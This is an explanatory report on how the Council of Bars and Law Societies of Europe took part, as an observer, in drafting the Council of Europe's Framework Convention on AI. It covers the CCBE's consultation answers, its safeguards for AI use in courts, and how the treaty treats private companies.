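# The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe and the Council of Europe's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence

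## The CCBE, the two committees and the role of an observer

The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) represents lawyers' professional bodies before European institutions. Two committees of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, prepared its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention). The Convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI and is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) studied from 2019 to 2021 whether a legal framework was feasible and what it should contain. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) then negotiated the text, which governments adopted in May 2024. The CCBE was an observer in both committees, so it could attend meetings and put forward its views but could not vote.

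A lawyer advising a client would want to know which AI activities the treaty covers, how far it binds private companies, and what a person harmed by an AI system can do. The CCBE could influence these points within the committees only as an observer.

### Whom the CCBE represents

The CCBE's members are organisations, and individual lawyers belong to it only through their national bar. According to the CCBE's *Annual Report* (2025), its members come from 46 countries, and through them it represents more than one million lawyers. Thirty-one are full members, nine are associates, five are observers and one is an affiliate; the observer membership of the Russian Federal Bar Association is suspended. "Observer" here is a category of CCBE membership, unrelated to the CCBE's own status at the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe also has 46 members, but they are states.

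Specialist committees prepare most of the CCBE's texts, and delegations from the member bars approve them in a Standing Committee or a Plenary Session. In 2025, the committee on professional ethics settled the wording of a new core principle on non-discrimination and equality, and the Plenary approved it that November. AI is mainly the responsibility of the IT Law Committee, whose work in 2025 included a response to the European Commission on high-risk AI systems and a guide for lawyers on generative AI. The CCBE has also set up a network of IT experts from its member bars, and the network's *Terms of Reference* gives the digitalisation of court proceedings as the reason. A CCBE position is therefore usually one that delegations from many national professions could accept. However, the CCBE credits some submissions only to the committee that wrote them, so not every CCBE document can be treated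 as the product of a plenary vote.

Bars care about AI rules partly because of confidentiality and partly because of the courts. A lawyer who gives a client's file to an outside AI service may lose control of information that professional secrecy protects, and the CCBE has warned more generally about what AI and large-scale data analysis could do to communications between lawyers and clients. At a conference that the CCBE held in the European Parliament in October 2025, speakers raised the integrity of judicial decision-making alongside secrecy and liability. In a Commission forum the same year, the CCBE argued that justice must remain a "human-driven process". In its 2021 answers to CAHAI, it had gone further and demanded that judges delegate no part of a decision to an AI tool. Lawyers also have a professional stake, since AI changes the work they sell. The CCBE mostly bases its case on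 the rule of law and the rights of clients, but these concerns are hard to separate from lawyers' own interests.

### The Council of Europe and the European Union

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states belong to it. It cannot legislate for its members as the EU does, and works largely through treaties that each state chooses whether to join. The EU's AI Act is a regulation that applies directly across the Union and puts duties on companies that sell AI systems and on organisations that use them. The Convention is a treaty open to countries outside Europe, and it binds whoever joins it. The EU has joined the Convention as well as adopting the Act. During the negotiations, the European Commission spoke for the Union on matters within the EU's exclusive competence.

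### From a feasibility study to a treaty

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, where member governments take the Council of Europe's decisions, gave CAHAI its mandate. CAHAI was to consult broadly and then examine whether a legal framework for AI based on the organisation's standards was feasible and what it might contain. It first met that November and agreed to set up three working groups, on policy, consultation and legal questions. Its feasibility study followed in December 2020.

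The consultation group had meanwhile been planning how to consult outsiders. The Council of Europe's *Draft Progress Report* (2020) states that CAHAI's member states had identified more than 220 stakeholders to consult, and that the group also wanted an online questionnaire that anyone could answer. The CCBE took part in the consultation in 2021. That December, CAHAI finished its work with a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework, which Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists as the closing document of this first stage.

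CAI took over on 1 January 2022 from CAHAI, which had studied and consulted. The Committee of Ministers told CAI to "establish an international negotiation process". In its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), the ministers set a deadline of 15 November 2023 but left open what the result would be, saying only that it could include a binding instrument of general scope. Later terms of reference from the Council of Europe moved the deadline to 30 April 2024, and CAI finished the text in March 2024.

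The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page lists the first signatories as Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the European Union.

CAI worked until the end of 2025, mostly on HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights. On 1 January 2026 the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) replaced it. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), CDNET looks after the Convention and promotes signatures and ratifications until the treaty enters into force and the countries bound by it can meet in a body of their own. That had not happened when CDNET first met in April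 2026. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) on that meeting lists the CCBE among the 34 organisations that CDNET admitted as observers, and notes in a footnote that the EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026.

### What a framework convention binds

A framework convention sets out general principles and obligations and leaves each Party, meaning a state or the EU once it is bound, to decide how to meet them in its own law. Once the Convention is in force, it binds the Parties that have ratified it under international law, as any other treaty would. Signature alone mainly indicates an intention to ratify.

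Companies are not Parties to the Convention, so it does not bind them directly. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has duties only under national or EU law, either because a Party passes a new statute to carry out the treaty or because an existing one already meets the treaty's requirements. Two Parties could both comply and still treat the same firm quite differently. The Convention gives Parties a further choice over AI in private hands, through a clause that the negotiators argued over until the end.

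Opinions differ on whether this looseness is a strength. The Council of Europe says the treaty's technology-neutral wording will help it last. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, agrees that flexible, principles-based drafting makes the treaty more robust, but expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit its effect. Both points seem right. If many governments can sign a text without rewriting their laws, it may change little in those laws. Supervision is also light. A Conference of the Parties, made up of their official representatives, will review how far the Parties have carried out the provisions. The treaty creates no new court, so a person with a grievance has to start with the remedies in national law.

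### What an observer could and could not do

The CCBE was an observer on both committees, first CAHAI and then CAI. *CAHAI Composition* (2022), published by Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group that was itself an observer, lists the CCBE. The Dutch organisation ALLAI also includes it in *Council of Europe starts drafting AI Treaty*, and recalls that the heads of the national delegations voted on admission and that CAHAI had 26 observers. The CCBE kept this status in 2022 because the Council of Europe carried over the civil society, business and academic observers of 2020-2021 by name in CAI's terms of reference. The International Bar Association, the Istanbul Bar Association and the Law Society of Ireland also represented the legal profession on that list.

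The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) sets out the general rules. It took effect on the day CAI began work; CAHAI had worked under an older resolution of 2011. Observers have no vote and cover their own expenses. They receive committee documents on the same basis as members, which is useful when meetings are closed to the public. They may also make proposals, but these can go to a vote only if a government on the committee sponsors them.

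As an observer, the CCBE had no vote, but CAI was an ad hoc committee, and under the resolution such committees vote only on procedure. On matters of substance they aim for unanimous conclusions, and if that fails they make a majority recommendation and record the dissent. The main difference was therefore that a government could hold up agreement, while the CCBE could only try to persuade.

Governments decide whether to admit an observer. The committee must normally be unanimous, so one state can block an application. At CDNET's first meeting, Türkiye objected to admitting the International Network Against Cyber Hate. The Council of Europe's draft report shows that the application was still pending after the Netherlands had the question reopened. Nothing suggests that anyone objected to the CCBE.

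### The closed drafting group

Observers were more closely involved in CAHAI's work than in CAI's. CAHAI's 2020 consultation group had 13 representatives of member states and ten participants and observers. The progress report does not name the ten, so it does not show whether the CCBE was among them. A representative of the Conference of INGOs, which brings together international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, coordinated one of the group's two subgroups. CAHAI's work was preparatory, however, and governments limited observers' involvement when negotiation of a treaty text began.

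A CCBE legal adviser attended CAI's second plenary meeting, held on 21-23 September. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) from that meeting records that CAI set up a drafting group of "potential Parties" to the treaty, meaning states and the EU. Observers could not join the group or attend its sessions.

Several of them protested in a letter to the chair, Thomas Schneider of Switzerland. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January plenary lists the signatories as AlgorithmWatch, the Conference of INGOs, Homo Digitalis, the Centre for AI and Digital Policy, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association. They asked for seats in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to observe it. Four member states spoke in favour of closer observation, well short of the support needed for a reversal. Under the general rules, a committee reopens a decision only if a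 member requests it and two-thirds of the votes cast are in favour. CAI noted the concerns and upheld the decision.

The CCBE is not among the organisations named in that dispute, but its absence does not show that it approved. It may have agreed with the letter without signing it, been content to work through written comments, or had other priorities that month. Nothing in the meeting report shows which explanation is correct.

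Sources also disagree about how the exclusion came about. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* relays a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had asked for a closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. According to that report, CAI never formally took the decision in September, and the secretariat wrote it into the minutes under American pressure. The claim about pressure rests on anonymous sources, and the official list of decisions contradicts the claim that there was no decision. The dispute about the minutes mattered much less after January, when the full committee considered the question openly and kept the group closed.

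Schneider answered the critics by saying that a plenary would come before and after every meeting of the drafting group. In the plenary beforehand, observers could comment and propose wording. A few days after the drafters had met, everyone in the plenary would receive the new text with reasons for the changes, and could comment again until the next plenary. By June 2023 the committee was working roughly this way. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) for that month, the plenary discussed Chapters I to VI first, and the drafting group then went through the same chapters with instructions to take the plenary's proposals into account. CAI also planned informal drafting meetings for the second half of the year, and allowed absent observers to send written comments on the issues to be examined there.

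Observers could influence the text this way. Schneider told the January meeting that comments from delegations, including observers, had already shaped the revised first draft. But observers were excluded from the negotiation between the two plenaries, so they could not hear which government resisted a phrase or answer an objection while the wording was still open. The Council of Europe later counted 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry as "actively involved" in developing the Convention. This figure is consistent with the exclusion of observers because it covers participation in the process as a whole.

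The CCBE had played a larger part in drafting another treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on the protection of lawyers, which it had itself proposed in a letter of September 2016. It was an observer on that expert committee too, but several of its members were also among the experts who drafted the text. Someone from a national bar could have joined CAI's drafting group only as part of a government's delegation.

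## What the CCBE asked for in the 2021 consultation

In May 2021, five months after the feasibility study, the CCBE told CAHAI what it wanted from a legal framework on AI by responding to a questionnaire. It answered most questions by choosing from fixed options, and added longer comments on risk, liability and the courts.

### How the consultation worked

CAHAI opened the consultation on 30 March 2021 and closed it on 9 May. Only institutions could take part, and the Council of Europe advised them on its *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI* page to allow up to 90 minutes. Its *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) counts 260 responses, of which 31% came from civil society, 28% from government, 20% from academia and 19% from business. Each response counted once, so the CCBE carried the same weight in these percentages as a single company. None of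 the five available groups suited a professional body well. The CCBE entered itself under "private business sector", so any breakdown by sector treats its answers as business opinion.

The Council of Europe published the CCBE's form in a compilation of all the responses. The form is stamped "5/7/21", which must mean 7 May. The French national bar's form is stamped "5/17/21", which is a valid date only if the month comes first, and the draft analysis is dated 17 June, before 5 July.

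For 20 statements, respondents could only mark a point on a scale from "I completely disagree" to "I fully agree", with no space for reasons. Other questions limited them to three or five choices. The CCBE had already objected to this kind of form in its response to the European Commission's White Paper on AI, where it complained that leading questions with closed sets of options made it impossible to express a meaningful opinion (CCBE, 2020). Many of CAHAI's respondents also found the format rigid. The secretariat replied in the draft analysis that limited options force people to set priorities. That is fair, but they also make single answers hard to interpret. For instance, when asked which applications could do most for human rights, the CCBE ticked only tools that promote gender equality and left "Smart personal assistants" blank. Its explanation instead discussed digital assistants for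 people with small civil claims and no lawyer, and live captions and translation in court.

The CCBE took much of its written text from its earlier papers on EU policy. One passage even calls on "the Commission" to protect the right to a human judge, although the form went to CAHAI. The earlier papers often give reasons that the form had no room for. They help explain the CCBE's thinking, but they concern EU law and are not demands about the treaty.

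The table compares some of the CCBE's answers with those of the French national bar (Conseil national des barreaux), the Council of Europe's European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI), and all respondents.

| Question or statement | CCBE | French national bar | ECRI | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems proven to violate human rights | Ban | Ban | Strong regulation and close monitoring | 55% for a ban |
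| Systems with a low impact on rights but a high probability of causing it | Binding law | Ban | Binding law | 58% for binding law, 4% for a ban |
| Company self-regulation is sufficient | Completely disagree | Rather disagree | Completely disagree | 85% disagree |
| Public bodies need higher transparency standards than private ones | Fully agree | Rather disagree | Completely disagree | 67% agree, 26% disagree |
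| Remedies need higher standards in justice than in consumer protection | Fully agree | Rather agree | Fully agree | 73% agree |
| Prohibit facial recognition in public spaces | Fully agree | Fully agree | Rather agree | 53% agree, 25% disagree |
| Include a specific liability regime for AI | Yes | Yes | No opinion | 60% yes |

### Which AI systems the framework should cover

The CCBE chose a "technologically-neutral and simplified" definition of AI, as did almost half of all respondents. CAHAI's sample wording described AI as the sciences and techniques for reproducing human cognitive abilities by machine. The CCBE argued that nobody can be certain what AI will be able to do, and that a general definition would still work as the technology changed. It also warned that different definitions in several European instruments would cause disputes, and asked CAHAI to take account of the one in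 the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, then about two weeks old. Otherwise the same product could count as AI under one set of rules but not the other.

The CCBE's own idea of AI was less settled than this answer suggests. In its *Considerations on the Legal Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, the CCBE (2020) had called the term too broad and imprecise to be of much use in legal analysis, and had limited the paper to machine learning, meaning systems that adjust themselves based on their own experience. In the questionnaire, it described AI as able to perform complex tasks if they rest on predetermined rules, which fits older software better. The best argument for a neutral definition may be that it covers both kinds of system.

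The CCBE was more critical of attempts to grade AI by risk. It wrote that sorting systems into "high" and "low" risk by abstract criteria was "too simplistic" and would produce badly built rules. The White Paper response gives the example of a court that uses one AI tool to manage its case files and another to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Both belong to the justice sector, but the second is far more dangerous. The CCBE therefore wanted legislators to study particular uses and write rules for each. In the same answer, however, it called justice a "high risk" sector.

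CAHAI framed three questions in terms of how serious and how likely a risk was. The CCBE chose binding law each time, so the level of risk did not affect whether it wanted legislation, though it may have affected what it wanted the legislation to contain. The French bar went further and chose a ban in all three cases.

When CAHAI asked which sectors needed a binding instrument, the CCBE named justice, law enforcement, and customs and border control. The first two were the most popular choices among all respondents, but only 23 of the 260 chose border control. The CCBE did not explain this third choice in the form, but in a position paper on the AI Act that October, the CCBE (2021) argued that facial recognition, profiling and prediction in migration control could violate the right to seek asylum. It wanted such systems banned or suspended until independent assessors had checked them against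 human rights law. Respondents could name only three sectors, so the CCBE's omission of health care and employment does not mean that it opposed binding rules there. The French bar added a comment that every sector needed them. The CCBE was more cautious, writing elsewhere in the form that some fields might need new legislation and others only guidance on how existing law applies.

The CCBE fully agreed with prohibiting facial recognition in public spaces, the issue that most divided respondents. Its main reasons were that the systems are worse at identifying people of some races and that they threaten the anonymity that lets people meet and protest freely. Better technology might fix the first problem, but it would make the second more serious. The CCBE noted that such systems become more dangerous as they become more accurate.

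It is less clear how permanent a ban the CCBE wanted. Elsewhere in the form it said the danger was disproportionate use, which suggests that some use could be acceptable. In 2020 it had wanted biometric identification in public to wait for specific EU rules. In October 2021 it again said this should wait until full compliance with human rights law was possible, but it also backed a call by the EU's data protection authorities for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in public. Its answer, "Fully agree", may therefore have meant support for a ban until adequate law existed.

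### What it wanted from private companies

The CCBE completely disagreed both that self-regulation by companies is sufficient to protect human rights and that it works better than government regulation. CAHAI also asked only which form of self-regulation was most efficient, and the CCBE chose ethics guidelines. The CCBE completely disagreed that existing law was enough, an answer only 24% of respondents gave.

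The CCBE fully agreed that public authorities should always be able to inspect the code behind AI systems in the public and private sectors for external audits. In 2020 it had accepted that opening systems to scrutiny would interfere with developers' trade secrets, and had asked only that the interference be proportionate. It wanted a binding instrument to include audits, regulatory sandboxes (in which developers try out a system under a regulator's supervision), and assessments of a system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It thought certification and quality labels could stay non-binding.

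The CCBE fully agreed that public entities should meet higher transparency standards than private ones, a statement that ECRI completely rejected. The CCBE's answer does not show support for exempting companies, because the statement compares two standards and leaves open how high the lower one should be. For example, a law could place a heavier duty on the police than on a bank by requiring the police to publish how their system ranks suspects, while requiring the bank to explain its credit decisions to customers and open its code to a regulator.

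The CCBE's later position on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or characteristics, supports this reading. The Commission's draft AI Act prohibited certain kinds of scoring by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The CCBE argued that the prohibition should also cover companies that sell or use such systems. The Convention's private-sector clause later made a similar distinction, leaving each Party to choose how to deal with private actors that do not work for public authorities. The CCBE's objection concerned a single practice under EU law, so it does not show what the CCBE would have thought of the clause. But the objection is hard to reconcile with a general wish to leave companies alone.

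Neither the CCBE nor ECRI could explain its answer on the form. ECRI named employment among the areas where AI most endangers rights, and may have expected as much openness from employers as from public offices. Lawyers may think first of the state's power to imprison people, or of defendants, who cannot take their cases to a competing court. Both bodies could want strict rules for companies and still answer this question differently.

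The CCBE supported binding rules for the private sector but did not propose a design for them. Its three priority sectors were mainly functions of the state, and its only example of harm by employers was software that preselects job applicants. It only "rather" agreed that public bodies and companies should always have a person responsible for reviewing algorithmic decisions, while the French bar and ECRI fully agreed.

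### What a person harmed by AI should be able to do

A person who does not know that an AI system played a part in a decision has little chance of challenging it. The CCBE fully agreed that people should always know when an AI system makes or contributes to a decision about them, have a right to a meaningful explanation, and be able to demand human review. It was slightly less firm on the broader idea that people should know whenever they interact with an AI system.

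The CCBE also named the possibility of challenging a decision and obtaining an effective remedy as one of five principles that justify regulating AI. The French bar used none of its five choices on this principle. However, when CAHAI asked why existing law falls short, the CCBE ticked four reasons but not the lack of specific rights, such as redress mechanisms, for the people affected. Respondents could tick any number of reasons, and 123 chose that one. The omission may have been an oversight, because the CCBE strongly supported such rights elsewhere in the form.

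The CCBE fully agreed that people need better access to a remedy when AI influences a decision in the justice system than when it influences one in consumer protection. An obvious reason is that a faulty risk score can keep someone in prison, while an overcharged customer can usually get a refund. As with transparency, this does not mean that consumers should have poor access to a remedy.

On compensation, the CCBE told CAHAI that an AI system may cause damage through its own autonomous behaviour without any defect in the traditional sense. Under fault-based liability, an injured person has to show that somebody acted wrongly. Strict liability does not require this, but European product liability law still requires a defect. If diagnostic software misses a cancer on a scan although its code has no error and the hospital used it properly, the patient may be unable to prove either fault or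 a defect. To prevent such a "responsibility gap", the CCBE suggested keeping both strict and fault-based liability and re-examining the burden of proof and the defences open to producers. It took this wording from its 2020 *Considerations*, including the reservation that this was the best approach "at least for the time being".

In its response to the White Paper, the CCBE preferred a separate EU instrument on AI liability to amending the Product Liability Directive, which it thought worked well for ordinary products. For AI, it wanted to remove two of the directive's defences: that the defect did not exist when the product went on the market, and that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed it. It thought a producer that still controls updates should be liable for defects that appear later. It also welcomed the idea of making the operator (whoever controls the risk of running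 a system and benefits from it) liable. It wanted compensation to cover the destruction of a victim's data.

The CCBE's questionnaire answer gave CAHAI little of this detail and did not name who should pay. The French bar raised that question and listed the author, developer, producer and user of an algorithm as candidates. Its submitted answer still contained drafting notes, including a reminder to insist on this point. Both bodies clearly supported a liability regime, but neither gave CAHAI a worked-out proposal.

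### Five safeguards for the courts

The CCBE's longest answer was about judges. It said that change is welcome where it improves justice or at least does not make it worse, and it did not oppose all AI in courts. But it feared that underfunded courts would adopt AI to save money, and that judges would end up signing whatever a system produced. It therefore asked for rules to be in place before any court introduced such tools, and listed five minimum safeguards. Its 2020 list had a sixth, compliance with the principles of the EU's data protection regulation. The CCBE may have dropped it because many Council of Europe states are outside the EU.

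In 2021 the CCBE asked that the parties always be able to tell which elements of a case came from an AI tool, both before the judgment and in it. In 2020 it had asked for this only in the judgment, but a party who first learns of the tool there can object only on appeal. The October 2021 paper also said that judges who rely partly on AI output should explain in the judgment why it was relevant.

The CCBE asked that judges never delegate all or part of a decision to an AI tool, and that everyone have a right to a human judge at every stage. This goes further than the statement CAHAI put to respondents, under which a human judge would review any decision taken by an AI system in judicial proceedings, because review still allows the system to decide first. The CCBE fully agreed with CAHAI's statement, as did most of the 93% of respondents who supported it. It also found the European Commission's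 position too weak, because the Commission had stressed only that a human must make the final decision.

It is hard to say when a judge who uses AI for help is delegating the decision to it. A program that searches case law leaves the decision to the judge, but one that drafts a convincing judgment may not, even if the judge is free to reject the draft. In October 2021 the CCBE tried to separate the two by proposing to prohibit systems whose output a judge might be tempted to adopt uncritically. It also wanted to delete a passage in the draft AI Act that envisaged AI helping judges apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The French bar took a similar position. It accepted that AI might offer new insight into some points in a case, provided the tool never bound the judge, but it listed even advisory tools for judgments and sentencing among the significant risks.

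On transparency, the CCBE said the parties should be able to check both the data that went into a tool and its reasoning. It later added that if nobody can adequately explain how a system reached a result, the court should disregard the result and remove it from the file. Taken literally, this would exclude many machine-learning systems, because their developers often cannot give such an explanation. The CCBE seems to have accepted this, at least where a person's rights depend on the outcome.

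The CCBE asked that both sides have reasonable time to contest an AI result before the judge begins to deliberate. Deliberation takes place without the parties, so a judge who first consulted a tool at that stage could rely on material that neither side had seen. Lawyers already have the right to answer the other side's evidence and arguments, and the CCBE wanted the same right to apply to AI output. It also worried that prosecutors might have more advanced tools than defence lawyers could afford. Elsewhere in the form, it asked for lawyers to have access to facilities for testing AI systems so that they could help ensure that these systems are properly deployed and reviewed.

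**Neutrality.** The CCBE asked that courts use only tools whose neutrality and objectivity can be guaranteed and verified. It was concerned that a system may reproduce the biases of its designers or its data, for example when police records reflect where officers patrol more than where people commit crimes. This is the least precise of the five requests, because the CCBE named neither a test of neutrality nor a body to apply one. Neutrality is also hard to guarantee for any system trained on past decisions.

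The CCBE continued to argue for these safeguards. In October 2024, its comments on the European Commission's priorities for digital justice still referred to the 2020 *Considerations* for its views on AI in the courts (CCBE, 2024).

The CAHAI secretariat's draft analysis of June 2021 reproduces all five principles almost word for word and attributes them to respondents "representing legal professions". It also repeats the CCBE's formula on strict and fault-based liability without naming its source. The analysis was meant for the CAHAI group preparing the elements of the legal framework, but the group did not have to follow it.

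## The treaty negotiations, 2022 to 2024, and the question of private companies

The first draft of the treaty covered governments and companies in the same way. The adopted text does so only when a company works for a public authority, and lets each Party choose how to deal with other companies. The CCBE attended most of the plenaries between January 2023 and March 2024, when CAI settled this question, but the attendance lists do not record what its representatives said.

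### The CCBE's attendance

*Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* counts ten CAI meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. A CCBE adviser attended the September 2022 meeting. The Council of Europe (2023) recorded no CCBE representative at the January 2023 plenary, where other observers protested against the closed drafting group. The CCBE's absence from their letter is therefore less telling. The Council of Europe's February list has no one from the CCBE either.

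In April 2023 the CCBE sent two people, according to the Council of Europe's list of participants: Anna Drozd, its senior legal advisor, and Jiří Novák of its IT Law Committee. Drozd is the only CCBE representative on the June and October lists. The December list includes nobody from the CCBE, but Drozd is on the lists for the last two plenaries, in January (*List of Participants*, 2024) and March.

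The table shows how many people each legal organisation had on these lists. The International Commission of Jurists (ICJ) is a human rights organisation, and the other three represent the legal profession.

| Plenary | CCBE | Istanbul Bar Association | International Bar Association | ICJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 January 2023 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 1–3 February 2023 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 19–21 April 2023 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
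| 31 May–2 June 2023 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 24–26 October 2023 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5–8 December 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 23–26 January 2024 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 11–14 March 2024 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The CCBE was therefore at five of these eight plenaries, usually with one person. The United Kingdom had 19 people on the list for January 2024. One well-prepared lawyer can make a useful proposal, but would struggle to follow every article of a treaty while also doing another job in Brussels.

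Written comments would reveal more about the CCBE's views. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022) contains the responses that CAI's secretariat had received by early September 2022. Its contents page lists seven member states, Japan, several Council of Europe bodies, IBM, Microsoft and six other organisations, including the Istanbul Bar Association and the ICJ. It does not list the CCBE, the International Bar Association or the Law Society of Ireland.

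The CCBE probably sent no written comments on the first draft, at least not in time for the compilation. It may still have commented in the plenaries, as observers were allowed to do.

### The May 2023 statement

On 25 May 2023, six days before CAI's sixth plenary opened, the CCBE (2023) published a statement on AI in the justice system and law enforcement. The CCBE repeated its demand for a human judge at every stage of proceedings and added that judges must take full responsibility for all decisions. It warned that predictive and profiling tools in policing and criminal justice may pose unacceptable risks, and noted that it had joined other organisations in calling for a ban on them.

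The statement asks "national, European and international authorities and organisations" to put rules in place before courts or police adopt AI. Ethical principles would come first, followed by operational rules for each use. The CCBE had told CAHAI something similar two years earlier, when it objected to sorting whole sectors into high and low risk.

The CCBE did not mention the treaty in its statement, although its adviser was attending the negotiations. As an example of ethical principles, it cited the Council of Europe's older, non-binding charter on AI in judicial systems. The Council of Europe keeps a copy of the statement on its document server, so somebody may have submitted it to one of the organisation's committees. The copy does not show which committee, if any, received it or whether CAI discussed it.

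At the end, the CCBE listed its work on AI: four policy papers and three publications from a project on lawyers' use of AI. None is about the treaty. But the list omits the CCBE's 2021 answers to CAHAI, so it is not a complete record of the CCBE's submissions to the Council of Europe and could also be missing a short comment on a draft.

The statement is better evidence of the CCBE's priorities. During negotiations over whether the treaty should cover companies, the CCBE wrote about judges and the police but not about lenders, employers or online platforms.

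### How the scope changed between drafts

Article 4 of the first draft, which the ICJ quoted in its comments, applied the treaty to the design, development and application of AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The article excluded only systems used for purposes related to national defence.

Even then, companies and governments had different duties, because Article 6 set extra rules for the public sector, including private actors working on its behalf. ECRI, the Council of Europe's anti-racism body, regretted this, arguing that discrimination by private actors is no less frequent or damaging. ALLAI, the Dutch organisation, welcomed the wide scope but objected that two of the draft's three proposed bans applied only to public authorities.

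Some governments wanted a clearer distinction between public and private actors. Switzerland asked CAI to take account of their "different responsibilities" and, where appropriate, to set specific requirements for government use. Japan found the scope unclear and too broad. Microsoft welcomed the aim of narrowing the gap between public and private requirements, though it accepted stricter rules for high-risk uses by public bodies. The dispute was therefore not simply between companies and everyone else.

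The negotiations started slowly. CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development* reports that, after the September 2022 plenary, eight civil society organisations called on the EU not to delay the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* followed in July 2023, combining provisions that delegations had provisionally agreed in a first reading with wording the chair proposed.

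By then the exemptions had become a separate concern. *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), reports that civil society groups called that month for a broad scope and "no blanket exemptions" for national defence or national security. ECNL represented the Conference of INGOs in CAI.

The Council of Europe (2023) published a draft on 18 December with the results of a second reading, but every provision was still subject to reservations. The rule on companies therefore remained open when the CCBE's adviser returned in January 2024. CAI finished the text that March, and the scope provisions became Article 3.

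The biggest change was in how the treaty used the category of private actors working for public authorities. The first draft used it to define who had additional duties under Article 6, while the adopted text uses it to define which private actors the whole treaty must cover.

### Defence, national security and research

National defence stayed outside the treaty throughout the negotiations. The ICJ attributed the exclusion to the Council of Europe's Statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit, but still wanted the exclusion deleted. It argued that human rights law continues to apply in wartime and that military technology is often put to civilian use later. Japan raised the practical difficulty that nobody may know at the design stage whether a system will serve a military or a civilian purpose.

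Japan also asked how "national defence" differed from the broader "national security". The adopted text treats the two separately. Matters of national defence fall outside the Convention altogether. A Party is not required to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that the Party still respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions.

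The understanding about human rights is useful, but it mostly restates obligations that the state already had. Under those obligations, an intelligence agency that uses AI to select people for surveillance must still respect privacy. However, the state need not apply the Convention's own rules, such as those on transparency or risk assessment, to that use.

The first draft had no general exemption for research. Some of its principles expressly applied to research and others did not, and Sweden asked why. Article 3 now excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory can therefore train a model outside most of the treaty's rules, but testing it on people claiming benefits would probably bring it under them.

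### The private-sector clause

Article 3 covers activities during the life of an AI system only if they have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This condition applies to everyone and partly meets a complaint from Microsoft, which had warned that the public-sector rules in the first draft would apply to email and spreadsheets.

When a public authority, or a private actor on its behalf, carries out an activity that meets this condition, the Party must apply the Convention. When any other company or private actor does so, the Party must still "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose.

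Each Party has to declare how it will meet this duty. It makes the declaration to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, either on signing the treaty or on depositing its ratification, and has two options:

- apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors as well;
- take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks.

Chapters II to VI contain most of the treaty's substance, including its principles, its provisions on remedies and its rules on risk assessment. A Party that chooses to apply them to companies takes on the same duties for companies as for public bodies, although it can fulfil them through different laws. If it chooses other measures instead, it must still achieve the treaty's general purpose but does not have to follow that list of duties.

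Article 3 does not define "appropriate" or require the measures to be new or legally binding. A Party might rely on existing consumer law, supervision by a financial regulator, official guidance or a mixture of these. It may also amend its declaration at any time.

The one firm limit is that a Party cannot use the clause to reduce its existing international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This limit matters more for members of the Council of Europe, because they are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which sometimes requires a state to protect people from private persons and companies. A country outside that system may have fewer such obligations, and so more freedom under the clause.

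### One scoring system, two users

Suppose a firm sells software that scores people on how likely they are to repay money. A welfare office uses the scores to decide which claimants to investigate for overpayment, and a private lender uses them to decide who gets a loan. The software gives unfairly low scores to people from districts where an ethnic minority lives, so both uses could lead to discrimination.

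The Party's declaration does not affect the welfare office. The office is a public authority, so the Party must apply the treaty's rules to it on matters such as transparency, equality, accountability and risk assessment. The same is true if the office pays the software firm to score the claimants, because the firm is then acting on the office's behalf.

If the Party has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, it must ensure that its law gives effect to the same principles when the lender uses the score. It need not copy the rules for welfare offices and could, for instance, have a financial regulator check the lender's risk assessments.

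A Party that has chosen other appropriate measures might point to an existing ban on discrimination in lending and a regulator's guidance on credit scoring. If those rules are good, they may protect rejected applicants well. But if applicants must prove discrimination themselves, and no rule requires the lender to disclose that it used a score, they may have no practical way to use their legal right. The Party could still argue that its measures, taken together, address the risk.

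Under either choice, the applicant's claim against the lender has to come from national law.

### The case for flexibility

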